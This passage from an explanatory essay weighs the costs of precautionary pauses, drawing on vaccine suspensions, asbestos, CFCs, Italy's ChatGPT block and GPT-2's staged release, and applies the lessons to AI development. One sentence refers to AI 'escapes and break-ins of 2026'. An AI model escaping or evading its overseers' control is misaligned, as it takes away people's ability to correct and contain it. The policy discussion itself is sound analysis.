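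The delay isn't quite over. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit until the government submitted proof of safety, a requirement close to the "prove it harmless" rule.

### The vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. The European Medicines Agency examined 25 serious cases among roughly 20 million vaccinated people, about one in 800,000. On 18 March, within a week of the first national suspension, the agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries soon resumed using it.

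The hazard was real, so the suspensions were not a false alarm in Hansen's sense. In April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect and put their frequency at around one in 100,000, several times higher than the first reports had implied. Several countries then reserved the vaccine for older people, who were at much greater risk from COVID-19. Critics argue that the suspensions did more harm than the clots because the virus was killing thousands of Europeans a day.

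Davide Faranda and colleagues (2021) modelled an interruption to vaccination in France and Italy and found that it would cause many more deaths from COVID-19 than it would prevent from clots, even with pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. They describe their results as Fermi estimates, meaning rough calculations from plausible round numbers. The actual number of extra deaths depends heavily on how quickly clinics made up the missed doses and how many people avoided vaccination afterwards.

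Public opinion of the vaccine clearly worsened. In YouGov polls, the share of people who considered it unsafe rose from 40% in February to 55% after the suspension in Germany, and from 25% to 52% in Spain. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up much better.

The effect on vaccine uptake is harder to measure. The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April 2021 after six similar clotting cases in about seven million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later. COVID-19 vaccinations across all brands peaked at about 3.4 million a day around the time the pause began. But most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their doses by then, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

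A short pause can produce useful information and still damage trust. If a regulator can tell who gains least from a product, it may do better to restrict the product for those people, as several countries eventually did.

### What waiting has cost

The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) are large collections of cases, most of them about authorities who acted too late. The first volume includes the cases of asbestos and damage to the ozone layer.

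| | First warning | First major restriction | Broad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, from a British factory inspector | 1931, British rules on dust | 1999, a British ban and an EU decision to ban remaining uses by 2005 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1974, from two chemists | 1978, an American ban on most CFC aerosols | 1987, the Montreal Protocol |

The asbestos inspector, Lucy Deane, reported harm to workers' lungs and described the fibres as sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Deaths followed in factories over the next decades. The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease and saved roughly €19 billion in building and compensation costs. In 1965 the link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven, but other asbestos diseases had been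 killing people for decades, so the delay was mostly a failure to act on an observed hazard.

CFCs are a closer match for a speculative hazard, because nobody had seen the damage when it was predicted. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland inferred from chemistry that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols four years later, when substitutes were easy to find, but other uses continued. Most governments agreed to limits only after 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the Antarctic ozone layer should recover around 2066.

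The ban on CFC aerosols is one of the best arguments for acting on a described mechanism before anyone observes the harm. It also supports starting with cheap restrictions, because it cost far less than immediately ending refrigeration would have and gave companies a reason to look for alternatives.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Both probably contributed in these cases. But the agency's case histories can't show how often waiting is a mistake, because it chose the cases for the first volume knowing that the hazards were real. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, but they are comparing a list compiled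 by critics of regulation with one compiled by its supporters.

A fair comparison would start with every hazard that had, say, a described mechanism but no recorded harm in 1980, and count how many proved real by 2020. It would also record which ones governments restricted. The count would give regulators a starting probability for a new hazard with similar evidence, although AI differs so much from earlier technologies that its hazards would still be hard to match with past ones.

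### Which costs carry over to AI

All these costs enter the break-even formula as part of *C*, except that a substitute hazard or a less careful rival can also reduce *e*, the share of the loss that a pause prevents. Researchers have measured few of them for AI:

| Cost of a restriction | Evidence from other fields | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits forgone | Measured for reactors, modelled for Golden Rice | Measured for one short ban, with mixed results; modelled for longer pauses |
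| Switching to something riskier | Measured for coal in Germany | Measured for tools that evade a ban; only argued for riskier models |
| Lost ground to less careful rivals | Little that transfers | Modelled and argued |
| Loss of trust after repeated alarms | Measured for tornado warnings | Only argued |
| Advantage to large, established companies | Measured for privacy law | Only argued |

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT was a rare natural experiment in what users lose when an AI system is withdrawn. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and service resumed about four weeks later. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. In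 a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found that experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more and better code for a short time. These results come from a brief ban on a 2023 chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how much a company would lose if a 2026 model that writes most of its software were withdrawn.

Estimates for longer restrictions come from models, such as Gan's figure of 13% of the value of five years of services. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, models the release of self-driving cars. It found that releasing the cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. The result depends on early use helping to improve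 the cars, and a ban prevents that learning.

**Substitution.** The first Italian study also found a jump in the use of software that bypasses internet blocks. Those people kept using the same chatbot, so the ban did not reduce their exposure. More worryingly, people who lose access to a well-guarded model may turn to an open-weight one without filters, much as Germany turned to coal. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its customers could fall back on the company's older models, which should have limited such switching. Nobody appears to have published figures on what those customers used instead.

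American regulators avoided trading one hazard for another with nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism but can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 they required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. The equivalent for AI would be to add a filter or remove a tool instead of withdrawing the model.

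A developer that pauses may lose customers, staff or a technical lead to a less careful rival. The reports that OpenAI's September pause put it at a disadvantage do not measure how large the disadvantage was. Lifland's estimate of how little time Anthropic's delay would gain comes from a forecasting model. Falling behind a rival may be the most important of the five harms for AI, because it can increase the risk the pause was meant to reduce, but it is also one of the least well measured.

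People who hear several false alarms may lose trust in warnings and ignore a real one. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing for people who issue disaster warnings, says this effect has "long been thought" to exist. It recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining false alarms afterwards. Some direct evidence comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that where a typical measure of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

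In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release did little harm and may have been sensible, but critics still cite it when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release. It is unclear whether such episodes make the public or governments less responsive to AI warnings. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 may have made them more responsive.

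Regulation can favor incumbents because large companies can spread the fixed cost of tests and lawyers over more customers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, websites reduced their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. A licensing rule for AI could have a similar effect. A rule that applies only to frontier companies, like the one Amodei proposes, would burden small developers less, but it could still discourage a newcomer from reaching the frontier.

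### Speculative harms and concrete benefits

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, argue in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. They want governments to follow the innovation principle, under which governments let companies introduce AI and add rules when specific harms appear. They warn that precaution would mean fewer and worse AI products and less economic growth.

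James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, similarly argues that excessive fear of nuclear power deprived the world of decades of clean energy, and that the same attitude could deprive it of the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The German figures support his claim about nuclear power. But they measure the loss of working reactors, whereas a pause in training delays a model that doesn't exist yet.

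The benefits of such a model are also inferred from trends and arguments. A developer that expects its next model to cure diseases has much the same kind of evidence as a critic who expects it to help someone start a pandemic. If speculative harms should count for little, the same discount should apply to speculative cures. The contrast Castro and McLaughlin draw is much stronger when a product is withdrawn, because people already rely on it.

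The innovation principle rests on the claim that most innovations pose modest and reversible risks. The usual reply is that some harms can't be corrected later. The claim is true of most software, but not of a dangerous model whose weights have been published, and even less of a model that could kill everyone. Past successes in correcting harms are evidence only about hazards that people survived.

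Excessive caution can also cause irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to restrict a technology. The Indian children who went without vitamin A and the Germans who died from coal smoke could not benefit from a later change of policy. But a society that has been too cautious can still change its policy for everyone who remains. This justifies giving extra weight to extinction and other permanent disasters, provided that there is evidence for the hazard and the restriction would reduce it. It does little to justify restrictions on AI systems whose worst plausible failures are local and easy to repair.
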